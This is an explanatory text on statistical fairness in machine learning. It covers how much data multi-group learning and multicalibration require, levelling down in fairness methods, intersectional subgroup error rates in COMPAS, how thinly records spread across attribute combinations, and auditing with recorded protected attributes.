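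Adaptive collection is slow because each round has to wait for the previous one. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) showed that with k groups, about √k rounds are enough to get the full reduction in samples, however small ε is. If some model can classify every group perfectly, three rounds reduce the number of samples from about dk/ε to d√k/ε, which is a tenfold reduction with 100 groups.

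Noisy labels reduce the advantage. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) assume that one classifier is best for every group but that some labels are wrong at random. With the same d and ε, one group needs about 2,000 records and ten groups need about 6,000, whereas ten groups with noiseless labels would need 2,200. The extra records are used to check that the model is nearly optimal for each group. This means distinguishing an error rate of, say, 25% from one of 30%, which takes about 1/ε² = 400 records from each group, however much the model has learned from the others. Matching each group's own unknown best error takes even more records.

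Multicalibration extends calibration within groups to a long list of groups that can overlap, such as women, people over 60, and women over 60. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that reaching error ε takes about ε⁻³ records when the list grows even slowly as ε shrinks, compared with ε⁻² for calibration on the population as a whole. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many records instead of four. For a short, fixed list, ε⁻² is enough, because the developer can predict the average outcome for each combination of groups.

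That shortcut also shows how little calibration guarantees. Scores of 40% for every borrower in A and 20% for every borrower in B are calibrated within both groups. But a bank that refused everyone with a score above 30% would refuse all of A, including the 60% who would have repaid. Multicalibration is a form of calibration within groups, so it generally rules out equal error rates when base rates differ.

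### Equality by making everyone worse off

The lender in that example could equalise its error rates by reversing some of its predictions for A, which would help nobody in B. Philosophers call this levelling down. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that many fairness methods for image classifiers are worse still because they lower accuracy for every group. Using the CelebA photographs, they penalised differences between men and women in the share of positive cases the model detected. As the difference shrank, accuracy for the worse-served group also fell.

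They explain that large networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so every group's training error is close to zero and requiring equal training errors leaves nothing to correct. The gap between groups appears only on new data. A model that guesses at random also satisfies equal error rates perfectly, so anything that damages a model can improve its fairness score.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging such methods by the accuracy of the worst-served group, which can't rise just because another group does worse. Levelling down then doesn't improve a model's score, but it can still happen, as the lending example shows. A developer should therefore also compare the other groups' error rates and, if two models tie on the worst-served group, choose the one that serves the others better. The method Zietlow and colleagues developed generated extra training images for the worst-served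 group and improved accuracy for that group.

The objection has less force when the model distributes a fixed number of places. If a care programme admits a sicker Black patient instead of a healthier White one, the place the White patient loses goes to someone with greater need.

### Groups that nobody listed

A guarantee for men and women separately, and for Black and White people separately, doesn't cover Black men. Lin, Gupta and Jagadish (2024), in *Mitigating Subgroup Unfairness in Machine Learning Classifiers*, report false positive rates in the COMPAS data of 9% for men and 7% for women, but 15% for Black men. (These are much lower than Chouldechova's figures, probably because of a stricter cut-off.)

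Lin and colleagues trace such gaps to combinations of attributes for which the training data have an unusual ratio of positive to negative cases, and edit the data until the ratio resembles that of similar combinations. In their main example, 882 of 1,279 people aged 25 to 45 with more than three earlier offences had reoffended, or 69%, compared with 39% in similar combinations. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to biased data collection, but the ratio alone can't show whether that is the cause or whether people with many earlier offences really reoffend more often. If they do, the model would learn something false from the edited data.

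Multicalibration can include any combination of characteristics that someone thinks to list, and automatic searches like the one for chest X-rays can suggest others. Neither helps with a characteristic that the data doesn't reflect, even indirectly. A content filter may be calibrated for every age, race and gender and still fail people who use a reclaimed slur, if nothing in the records identifies them.

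### Ten people per combination

Treating every combination of attributes as a separate group soon leaves too few people in each. Five attributes with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 records average about ten people per combination. Hoeffding's margin for an error rate measured on ten people is 43 percentage points. Real records are also spread unevenly across combinations. If each attribute has one value that only 10% of people share, and the attributes are independent, the expected number of people with all five rare values among the 10,000 is 0.1.

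Lin and colleagues ignore combinations with 30 people or fewer, which here would exclude almost all of them. Multicalibration looks more promising, because the bound on how much data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from the 20 single-attribute groups to all 1,024 combinations multiplies that bound by about 2.3.

That figure is of limited help because the definition weights a group's calibration error by the group's share of the population. If a group makes up one in 1,024 people, predictions that are always completely wrong for it add only about 0.001 to the measured error, far below a tolerance of 0.05. Limiting the error to five percentage points within a group that makes up 1% of the population would require ε = 0.0005, which makes ε⁻³ eight billion records.

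A more modest aim is to check pairs of attributes. There are 160 combinations of two values, with an average of 625 people in each. If every group had 625 people, the margin of error that holds for all 160 at once would be about 8 points. For combinations with fewer people, a multilevel model can also use data from similar people, as Homan and colleagues' model did for annotators, but its estimates for the smallest groups then depend mostly on the assumption that those groups resemble the others.

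Cooper and colleagues suggest letting a system decline to decide when models trained on resampled data disagree about a person. This avoids arbitrary decisions, but one group may have to wait for a human decision more often than another. In a standard income dataset, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

### Recording the groups

All these methods require records of characteristics such as race or health, which people may have good reason to keep private. But leaving these characteristics out of a model's inputs does not make the model fair. The health algorithm did not use race as an input and was still biased. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. A developer can keep such records for audits without giving them to the model, and EU law now permits this under strict conditions.

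An audit also needs far fewer records than training. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares possible labels for the same health data using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the total. With 512 people in each group and error rates around 20%, an auditor could measure the difference in error rates to within about five percentage points. Group DRO needs group records for all its training data, but not when the model is in use. Multicalibrated models generally need group records during use as well, because the groups are defined by the model's inputs.

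Asking for the information can bring back the selection problem. If the model does worse on members of a group who don't state their ethnicity than on those who do, the audit will underestimate the group's error rate. Reweighting by ethnicity can't correct this, because nobody knows which of the records with no stated ethnicity belong to the group.
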